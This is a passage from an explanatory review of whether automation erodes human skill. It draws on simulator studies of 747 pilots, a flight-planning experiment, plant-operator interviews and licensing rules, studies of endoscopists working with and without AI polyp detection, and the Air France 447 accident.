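The researchers tested hand control by leaving the route in the flight management computer and varying the rest of the automation. Each pilot flew one arrival with the autopilot, flight director and autothrust on, another with only the autopilot off, and a third on raw data, working the controls and thrust by hand. The pilots also flew an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) in both hand-flown conditions. The researchers counted a miss when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the needle to the end of its scale.

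### Hand control

The table shows how many assignments the pilots missed.

| Assignment | Autopilot on | By hand with flight director and autothrust | By hand on raw data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: localizer | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: glide path | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
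| Approach: speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | – | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

(For missed-approach speeds, the text of the paper has the two hand-flown conditions the other way round. The table is more plausible, since autothrust was controlling the speed in the flight-director condition.)

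The pilots missed 34 of 336 assignments (10%) when flying on raw data. The few who strayed from the localizer or glide path noticed quickly and abandoned the approach. Casner and colleagues concluded that instrument scanning and control were largely intact. They also found no significant link between recent practice and performance on the arrival or approach. However, the study had little chance of detecting a link, because only two of the 16 pilots said they practised on raw data at least sometimes.

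Pilots missed few altitudes on the arrival, but those misses averaged 732 to 968 feet, depending on the condition. Clumsy handling alone is unlikely to put an airliner that far from its altitude, so some errors counted against hand control may be mental, as with the private pilots tested in the 1980s. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots had trouble with autothrust when they used it without the autopilot.

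### Navigating by radio beacon

For the navigation test, the researchers took away the flight management computer and its map, so the pilots had to navigate by VOR beacons, ground stations whose signals show an aircraft's bearing from them. A pilot tunes the receiver to a beacon, sets a course to or from it and follows a needle. At each waypoint, the pilot has to look up the next leg on a paper chart and set the equipment again. All 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in this, but none said they practised it even sometimes.

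| Task | Misses |
|---|---:|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Respect the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published missed-approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. The altitude misses averaged 4,686 feet, because four pilots never began a descent they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Three others descended below the minimum altitude, the lowest they could safely go without seeing the runway. Three pilots were at least three nautical miles off when they announced the missed approach point, where a pilot who still can't see the runway must give up the landing.

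Nearly all the pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. They had trouble going back to the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

The list overstates the number of errors because it counts one slip twice for the four pilots who didn't set the final approach course and then passed two miles or more to the side of the missed approach point. Each pilot also had ten chances to make an error, and together they missed 27 of 160, or 17%. If misses at that rate fell at random, about 84% of pilots would make at least one. The same calculation for the hand-control test gives 89% of pilots missing at least one of the 21 raw-data assignments. It is therefore less remarkable than it sounds that only one pilot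 made no errors.

The sample was also small. Six of 16 pilots is 37.5%, but the share among all such pilots could be quite different. The ends of an exact 95% interval are the two values of p, the true share, that satisfy these equations:

Σ C(16, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁶⁻ᵏ = 0.025, adding up k = 6 to 16

Σ C(16, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁶⁻ᵏ = 0.025, adding up k = 0 to 6

Here k is the number of pilots who miss the heading, and C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k pilots from 16. The first equation gives 15% and the second 65%. This range assumes a random sample, and the pilots were volunteers, but it is still enough to rule out that very few such pilots would miss the heading.

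### Three faulty instruments

The researchers then secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument failures and gave each pilot three of them. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in the second, the heading indicator was wrong. In both cases, other instruments in the cockpit still gave correct readings. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed indicator wrong.

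| Response | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Left the altitude or heading, or set off a stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |

The pilots almost always noticed a problem but often dealt with it too late. Twelve of the 16 followed the bad altimeter more than 300 feet away from the assigned altitude, even though the flight director was still giving correct guidance. The 12 included all five pilots who didn't check another altimeter and seven of the 11 who did. Thirteen pilots eventually diagnosed the fault, including at least nine of those who had left their altitude. The altitude alerter, which sounded when they strayed, may have helped them.

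In the airspeed failure, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn that the wing was close to stalling. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Eight of the 16 pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other eight had between 4 and 13.

Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they did no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. In that case, the pilots may never have acquired a general ability to make sense of puzzling readings, and their poor results would not be due to skill decay.

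### Faster, or just unused for longer?

Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reported that extensive automation "causes pilots to lose proficiency" in some cognitive skills. The 747 study can't establish that because the researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots. Many of the pilots had probably been good at radio navigation, but the only evidence was their memories of their training.

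Comparing the two kinds of skill is harder still, because the pilots had last practiced them at such different times. A 747 pilot may have landed by hand the week before the test and last navigated by beacon many years earlier. Even if both skills faded at the same rate, navigation would look worse. A fair comparison needs an equal time since last practice for both skills, as in the 1971 experiment on trainees who stopped flying for four months. With working pilots, researchers could compare navigation with a hand-control task that pilots also rarely practice, such as flying by hand at cruising altitude.

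The size of the contrast also depends on which errors count as serious. On the raw-data missed approach, pilots missed 12 of 32 speeds, or 37.5%, the same as the share of pilots who missed the published heading in the navigation test. These error rates alone don't show that one skill has decayed more. Casner and colleagues treat the speed errors as rustiness and the heading errors as a more worrying failure. That is a reasonable judgement about consequences, since a wrong heading near high ground can be fatal, while a pilot can usually correct a speed that is 15 knots off. Finer scoring would also have picked up smaller losses of hand control, like those in *Flying the Needles*.

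Whatever the cause, the study shows that a group of current, experienced 747 pilots had serious difficulty with tasks they would face if their navigation computer or instruments failed.

### What the pilots were thinking about

Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots did worse because they had stopped following the flight management computer's work and so missed the practice they could have got from checking it. They looked for evidence in the pilots' answers to the two-minute questions about their thoughts.

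The pilots answered 1 if they were thinking about the task in front of them (such as following the glide path), 2 if they were thinking about something else to do with the flight (such as which approach they might get), and 3 if they were thinking about something unrelated (such as dinner or a holiday). They didn't have to reveal the thought itself, which makes an honest answer easier.

The share of wandering thoughts (3s) fell from 20% with the autopilot on to 11.7% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw data. Wandering thoughts had no significant correlation with hand-control errors, but they did correlate with navigation errors (r = 0.56). Pilots whose minds wandered more over the whole session also had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = 0.76).

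Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, which is about 31% for navigation and 58% for the stall warnings. Both figures are rough because they come from 16 pilots. Converting r to z = artanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96 ÷ √(16 − 3), and converting back gives a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation and 0.42 to 0.91 for the stall warnings. The navigation correlation could therefore be very weak. The stall-warning correlation looks stronger, but a few pilots with ten or more warnings could have influenced it heavily. The researchers give no such correlation for the altimeter and heading failures, which suggests they found nothing notable there.

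Casner and colleagues inferred that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they stay mentally involved while the automation flies. The correlations fit that explanation and others. A pilot whose mind wanders with the autopilot on may be less attentive in general, and so make more errors in any demanding test without having lost any skill. People also differ in working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, cite research showing that people with more working memory are better at keeping their minds on tasks that demand concentration. Such people might also navigate better from a paper chart.

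### Errors without any loss of skill

*Vigilance impossible* reports another part of the same simulator sessions, in which the 16 pilots watched while a colleague flew. Their job included calling out as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude. Airline pilots do this on every flight, yet the 16 missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made them all.

Skill decay can't explain the missed callouts, because pilots never stop practising them. Distraction explains part of the problem. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they had nothing else to do, but only 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. Some of the navigation errors, such as forgetting to start a descent after reading it aloud, look much like missed callouts. The extra work of tuning beacons and reading charts could have caused these errors even in pilots whose navigation skills hadn't faded.

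The evidence that mind-wandering directly causes errors is mixed. On arrivals, pilots who reported being on task at the next probe had made 91% of their callouts, compared with 68% for those who reported that their minds were wandering. On approaches, the on-task pilots had made 70% and the others 92%. Casner and Schooler think this is because the approach had more natural breaks, and pilots saved most of their daydreaming for those. Pilots' answers to probes just before a callout didn't predict whether they would make it, possibly because the probe served as a reminder.

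In the navigation test, pilots reported unrelated thoughts only 5% of the time, so daydreaming is unlikely to account for most of the errors. It is still plausible that pilots made errors because they were busy or generally inattentive.

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 other 747 pilots fly an arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport. The pilots could choose a lower level of automation, at which they worked out for themselves when to start descending, or a higher level, at which the computer did this for them.

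| What pilots were thinking about | Lower automation | Higher automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| The task in front of them | 50% | 27% |
| Other matters to do with the flight | 29% | 56% |
| Something unrelated | 21% | 18% |

Pilots thought ahead more when they used more automation, as its designers had hoped, and their minds wandered no more often. They reported unrelated thoughts in 21% of probes when they were on course to meet an altitude or speed restriction, and in 7% when they were about to miss one. So unrelated thoughts accompanied good performance in this study, but poor performance in the skills study. These findings are compatible, because a good pilot may relax when a flight is going smoothly and still daydream less overall than a weak one. A wandering mind at a given moment is therefore a poor sign of fading skill.

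The comparison between levels is limited because the pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one.

### Giving people automation and taking it away

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running an experiment in which they choose who uses the automation. Volz (2018) did this at Iowa State University in *Cognitive Skill Degradation: Analysis and Evaluation in Flight Planning*. Volz first interviewed pilots about flight planning, and they identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to suffer without practice. Volz then taught flight planning to 59 students who had never done it before.

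The students learned to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use to work out headings, times and fuel. They practised until they got every question on a practice test right, then returned for five sessions, two weeks apart. One group used the slide rule every time. A second alternated between the slide rule and a tablet version that did the calculation. A third used the slide rule in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three between. Forty-six students completed all five sessions.

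| Share of answers correct | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slide rule throughout | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
| Tablet in the middle | 78% | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 37% |

Between the first and last sessions, scores fell by 40 percentage points in the group that had relied on the tablet and by 20 in the group that had not, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). (Volz reports these figures for the change, but the table gives slightly different ones.) The tablet group also found the last session harder work and took longer to complete it, at 10 minutes against 6.8. But the three groups' scores in that session did not differ significantly.

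Even the students who used the slide rule every time lost 20 points in the first two weeks and never regained them. One training session was evidently not enough for them to learn the skill well, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were wrong. Airline pilots build up their navigation skill over years, so it might fade quite differently.

The experiment also had no group that stayed away altogether. We can partly make up for this by comparing each group's first two attempts with the slide rule:

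| Weeks between attempts | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 73% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 45% |
| 8 | 78% | 37% |

The drop was bigger after longer gaps, as one would expect if the students were simply forgetting and the tablet sessions made no difference. These figures fit Volz's conclusion that using the tablet was no substitute for practice, but they aren't evidence that it did any harm beyond the lost practice.

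The test measured whether students could get the right answer from a slide rule, and didn't measure estimation separately. It provides even less evidence about fault-finding. When students used the tablet, they had printed instructions listing the exact steps, so they had little reason to check whether the answer made sense.

### Later studies of airline pilots

Nobody appears to have repeated the 747 study with new pilots. Ten years after it, Lubold and colleagues still described research on cognitive skills in aviation as relatively new. Their study of pilots who had been away from flying is the closest successor, and some of its findings resemble the 747 pilots' trouble keeping track of what comes next. On the final approach, current pilots slowed down and lowered the flaps and landing gear at fairly consistent points, while several who had been away did so unusually early or late. Two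 of those who were late also forgot to call for the landing checklist. When pilots returned five months later, two forgot to set the autopilot to capture the approach, and one flew across the localizer without noticing until the controller asked.

These errors suggest that pilots lose track of a flight more easily after a long break, but they can't show whether supervising the automation every week has the same effect.

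### Does following along preserve skill?

There is good reason to expect active monitoring to help, because retrieving something from memory strengthens it. A pilot who works out the next heading before looking at the display should remember better how to do it. The pilots Volz interviewed recommended something similar, estimating the answer first and then comparing it with the computer's exact calculation. *Thoughts in Flight* also cites a 2006 experiment by Casner in which even a perfunctory conversation about where the aircraft was and where it was going restored pilots' awareness of their position. But this benefit during the flight doesn't show that the skill lasts longer.

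The main objection is that people may not be able to keep it up. Altitude callouts are already a formal monitoring procedure, and experienced pilots missed a quarter of them even with an experimenter watching. The monitoring role seems to encourage the mind to wander. With the automation at its highest level, pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 41% of probes when they were the monitoring pilot and 21% when they were nominally flying, although both roles required about equally little of them. Adding more checks could also backfire if each new one distracts from the others.

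Casner and colleagues recognised this problem. They recommended more active monitoring but called for research into how it affects skill and whether people can get better at it. Volz's design could be adapted to answer the first question. One group would estimate each answer before using the tablet, a second would just use the tablet, and a third would skip these sessions. All three would then go back to the slide rule. A version with airline pilots would test their radio navigation, require some of them to make a prediction at each waypoint during several months of ordinary flights, and then repeat the test.

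## Do plant operators and others who supervise automation lose skill too?

Whether supervising automation reduces skill is less clear for plant operators than for pilots, because researchers have rarely tested working operators. The most relevant retention experiment used university students and staff on a simulated plant. Operators at real plants have described how automation changed their work, but nobody appears to have measured their manual skill before and after automation. The closest measurement comes from medicine, where researchers compared doctors' unaided performance before and after the introduction of an automatic aid.

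### Eight months away from a simulated plant

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, taught 25 people at the University of Hull to run a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which they designed to resemble process control. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and a change in any of these affected the others. When something failed, participants had to take over by hand, find the fault and order a repair. They also had to acknowledge alarms and, every three minutes, record the oxygen tank levels.

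All 25 participants trained for about six hours on the same faults. Thirteen learned to follow set procedures, and their instructor declined to explain how the parts of the system affected one another. The other 12 learned how the system worked and had to predict what each fault would do. Both groups could consult a fault-finding guide, even during the tests. They did not practise for the next eight months. Then 17 of them (ten from the procedure group and seven from the system group) had a three-minute warm-up and repeated a one-hour test.

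The test included faults that participants had practised and similar new ones. In the hardest cases, the control panel for one variable failed and could not be repaired, so participants had to find an indirect method, such as cooling the cabin by letting in liquid nitrogen.

| Measure | Before the break | After eight months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time out of limits: practised faults | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Time out of limits: new faults | 2.4% | 1.9% |
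| Time out of limits: control panel failures | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| Faults misdiagnosed at the first attempt | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| Time to identify a fault: procedure group | 92 s | 131 s |
| Time to identify a fault: system group | 109 s | 113 s |
| Tank readings missed | 10.9% | 14.9% |

In a study by Sauer and colleagues, control errors on practised faults doubled. The increase was statistically significant but only half a percentage point, or about two seconds in a seven-minute fault. The changes for new faults, misdiagnoses and tank readings were not significant. Sauer and colleagues wrote that they saw no evidence that people had forgotten how to control the system, which is slightly too strong given the increase in control errors.

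The break itself is unlikely to have caused the big improvement on control panel failures. The baseline was the first hour of a three-hour first session, so participants had two more hours of practice after it. They then answered questions about the control panel failures, which may have led them to think about solutions. Sauer and colleagues favor the questions over the practice as an explanation, because performance did not improve during the later hours of the first session. Participants also intervened nearly twice as often after the break, so they may have become less cautious.

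The clearest loss was in the speed of diagnosis. The procedure group took about 40% longer to identify faults after the break, while the system group's speed hardly changed. The researchers suspected that the procedure group kept its accuracy by spending more time with the guide, but they didn't record how often anyone used it. The result suggests that people who understand a process can work out what they have forgotten. However, the system group was not significantly better at controlling the process, partly because its members sometimes switched more subsystems to manual than they could manage.

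With 17 people, the study could easily have missed real losses. The researchers put its statistical power between 0.12 and 0.52, so their best comparison had only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The participants were also novices who stayed away from the simulated plant completely, whereas a plant operator has years of experience and watches the process on every shift. Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank's later experiment on refresher training has the same limitation, because they also trained novices on a simulated plant.

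### How a plant differs from a cockpit

Because a plant responds slowly, an operator has more time than a pilot to look up a forgotten step or ask a colleague, but has to predict the effect of each action instead of watching the result and correcting it right away. Sauer and colleagues greatly sped up their simulation to fit it into an hour, so participants got faster feedback than they would in a plant. If fast feedback helps people recover manual control skills during a test, the experiment may make process control skills look easier to retain than they are.

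Nuclear crews follow written procedures in an emergency, so they depend less on memory. But the procedure has to fit the fault, and the crew has to recognise which one applies. An experiment that makes people work from memory may therefore overstate how much forgetting would matter in a control room, and one that gives them a guide to all the faults may understate it.

Nuclear plants also have larger crews than airliners. One person may run the reactor and another the turbine while a shift supervisor watches both, so a colleague can catch a mistake. But automation can shrink a crew. *Operator Experiences on Working in Screen-Based Control Rooms* (Salo, Laarni and Savioja) covers four conventional power plants and one nuclear plant in Finland. At three of the conventional plants, one operator now ran a plant or unit that two or three people had previously run together. That operator had to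 know more of the process and had no colleague alongside to fill gaps in that knowledge.

Operators go longest without practising the tasks that rarely arise. A power reactor typically runs for 18 months to two years between refuelling shutdowns, and several crews share the shifts, so an operator can go years without starting up the reactor. Even a long-haul pilot, by comparison, usually makes a take-off or landing every month.

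### What operators say about their own skills

Salo and colleagues interviewed 28 people, nearly all of them operators, after the plants had replaced some or all of their old panels with computer screens and more automation. Some had less than two years' experience and others more than 20. The operators said their work had shifted from moving controls to supervising automation. Those at the conventional plants said they still needed to know how to run the process by hand in case the automation failed, and that they now had to understand the automation as well.

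Some operators had found their own ways to keep in practice. Those who could choose between old and new controls sometimes carried out operations by hand to remember how the system worked. Operators could have trouble remembering where to find information on the screens after several weeks' holiday, so many paged through every display regularly, often on each shift. To prepare for rare events, they reread procedures and incident reports or discussed difficult situations with experienced colleagues. Only the nuclear plant had a training simulator, and its operators wanted more practice with disturbances.

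These accounts show that operators worry about forgetting, but the researchers did not test whether anyone controlled the plant less well. Many operators thought they had become more effective overall because the new systems gave them better information and helped them diagnose faults faster, and no operator wanted the old system back.

Unfamiliarity with a new interface can easily look like skill decay. At the nuclear plant, the turbine side had gone digital while the reactor side still had conventional panels. Some reactor operators said they used to know the turbine controls well but now felt unsure of them. They may have remembered everything they knew about the turbine but never learned the new screens.

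### Manual feedwater control

Controlling the water supply to a reactor's steam generators would be a good test of whether operators lose skill. The task is difficult because adding cold water can collapse steam bubbles, making the measured water level fall briefly even though the steam generator now contains more water. An operator who reacts by adding still more will overshoot.

Older automatic controllers often worked poorly at low power, so operators controlled the feedwater level by hand during start-ups. Digital controllers can control the level at every reactor power, according to *Improving Reliability Through Digital Feedwater Level Control*, guidance from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. When they take over this work, operators lose regular practice at a task they may have to do by hand again if the controller fails.

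No study appears to have tested operators on this task before the change and again some years later, and there seems to be no such comparison for chemical plants or conventional power stations either. The Finnish interviews don't help here, because feedwater was the one turbine-side system that the nuclear plant had not yet modernised. Fewer reactor shutdowns after an upgrade wouldn't show whether operators had kept their manual skill, since a better controller would reduce shutdowns even if every operator's skill got worse.

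Plants could measure this fairly easily. *BWR modernization project* describes a switch from analogue to digital feedwater control at a European reactor, where the engineering firm Tecnatom installed the new system in the training simulators early. An instructor with such a simulator could have each operator hold the water level by hand before the plant changes over, then repeat the exercise every year. Comparing the results with those of operators at a plant that kept its old controller would show how much of any change came from the upgrade.

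### Hours on shift and requalification

US reactor operators hold personal licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two federal rules are meant to keep them competent. Under the first, 10 CFR 55.53, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, in a position that requires the licence, to keep it active. Anyone who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift duties under a licensed operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures, before returning to normal work.

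This rule helps keep operators familiar with the plant and its current condition. It does much less to maintain manual skill, because it requires hours on the job rather than specific operations. An operator could spend all seven shifts watching a steady process without switching any control to manual.

The second rule, 10 CFR 55.59, deals with particular skills. Operators go through successive requalification programmes, each lasting no more than two years. They must pass a written examination and an annual operating test. They must also carry out listed operations, some every year and the rest every two years. The annual list includes start-ups, shutdowns, handling a loss of coolant, and manual control of steam generators or feedwater during start-up and shutdown. Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't get to do in the plant.

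An operator on this schedule would practise manual feedwater control every year, even if a digital controller had taken over the task in the plant. Plants don't all have to follow the schedule, because the Commission may instead approve a programme based on a plant's own analysis of the job. Regular testing also makes decay harder to study, because an operator who does well may have kept the skill since the previous year or regained it in training just before the test.

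### Train drivers

Some railways have the drivers of automated trains drive by hand at set intervals, which makes them judge the braking themselves. On a typical automated metro line, the driver normally closes the doors and presses a button, and the system then accelerates the train, keeps to the speed limit and stops at the next platform.

Railways can have drivers practise manual driving at fixed intervals with less risk than airlines, because the signalling system can still stop a train that goes too fast or passes a stop signal. Fixed intervals also prevent drivers from going months without practice, as reluctant pilots can. But the practice is a precaution, so it isn't evidence that skills decay. To measure its benefit, a railway would have to compare drivers who practise at different intervals, for example by how accurately they stop.

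### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Artificial intelligence (AI) can analyze the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

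Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly three months before the system arrived and three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after it arrived, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

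The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. There was no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after, although these numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

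If AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The endoscopists had used the system for only a few months, and they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists came to rely on the AI and so became less focused and less motivated when it was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. If so, the endoscopists still had the skill but were using it less, and they were more like pilots who monitor inattentively than pilots who have forgotten how to navigate.

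### Other explanations for the drop

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. In their discussion, the researchers mention only the difference in sex, though they adjusted for both in their analysis. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

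Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, raised workload as a possible explanation in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. But these figures leave out the screening procedures that had stopped, so total workload may have risen less. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the 795 procedures, which would be a striking coincidence if these were all the eligible patients at four clinics in different towns.

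Colonoscopies done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The lower rate may mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on.

The drop also varied greatly between centres. The later figures below come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its totals.

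| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it can't explain the overall drop unless results were unusually good across the whole first period.

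Such uneven changes also make the overall result less certain than it looks. The main test treats the 1,443 patients as independent, but patients at the same centre share doctors and local conditions. A t test that treats each of the four centres' changes as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.09, compared with the published 0.0089. A test with four observations is weak, so this doesn't show that the drop was due to chance.

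### Replies and later studies

In December 2025, the journal printed several letters about the study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who get reliable help may shift their attention to other parts of the job. They considered this harmful only if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the help is missing. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study only to generate hypotheses. They also cited *Flying the Needles* as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' skills, although that experiment compared two highly automated fleets.

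*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on. In Norway, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

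| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, if the two measures are comparable.

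The results may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work while the Norwegians had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their averages cover a whole phase, so a short dip at the start might not show up.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years while half its rooms had AI. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill. But the study had no group that never used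 AI, and doctors may improve over three years anyway, so that improvement could hide some harm.

A much larger US study had the comparison group that the others lacked, but it didn't measure unaided skill. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, reported on Veterans Health Administration hospitals and clinics, some of them randomly selected to receive AI devices. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. Temporarily switching the devices off at some of the 42 sites would be a much stronger test of skill loss than the Polish study.

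An editorial published with the US study raised a different concern, that AI could keep trainees from acquiring the skill and hide the weakness until someone takes the AI away. The Norwegian trial offers only limited reassurance, because its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase.

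## Has lost skill caused accidents?

Poor hand flying has contributed to fatal airliner accidents, but it is much harder to show that the pilots had once flown better. After the crashes of Air France 447 and Asiana 214, investigators looked closely at manual flying and recommended more practice, but neither investigation compared the pilots' flying with an earlier test of the same skills.

### Air France 447

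On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's accident investigation authority, traces the accident to a brief loss of airspeed readings. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot and autothrust, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that sense the air pressure from which computers calculate airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a backup mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. (A wing stalls, and loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle.)

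The pilot flying needed to make only moderate sidestick movements, mostly to keep the wings level, because the aircraft almost held its own pitch in alternate law. The two co-pilots should then have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which covered pitch and thrust and included switching off the flight director.

Instead, the pilot flying moved the stick almost fully from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed quickly. The other co-pilot recognised that the airspeed readings had been lost, read out warning messages, noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

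Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was descending at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than three minutes after the captain's return.

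### What the Air France crew had practised

In the previous 30 days, the pilot flying had made one landing, the other co-pilot two and the captain three. These counts are close to the averages for the long-haul pilots in the Munich experiments. The other co-pilot had flown the outbound leg to Rio himself to meet a recency requirement.

Landings would have been poor practice for this failure anyway. Neither co-pilot had any training in hand flying at high altitude, which the BEA lists as a factor in the accident. Few airline pilots get such practice on regular flights either. The co-pilots seem never to have acquired the skill needed here.

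Both pilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, so a long gap since training can't explain why they didn't use it. But the exercise was very different from the real failure. In the simulator, the airspeed readings differed without any warning messages. Over the Atlantic, the crew faced a rapid series of messages, none of which was an unreliable-airspeed warning.

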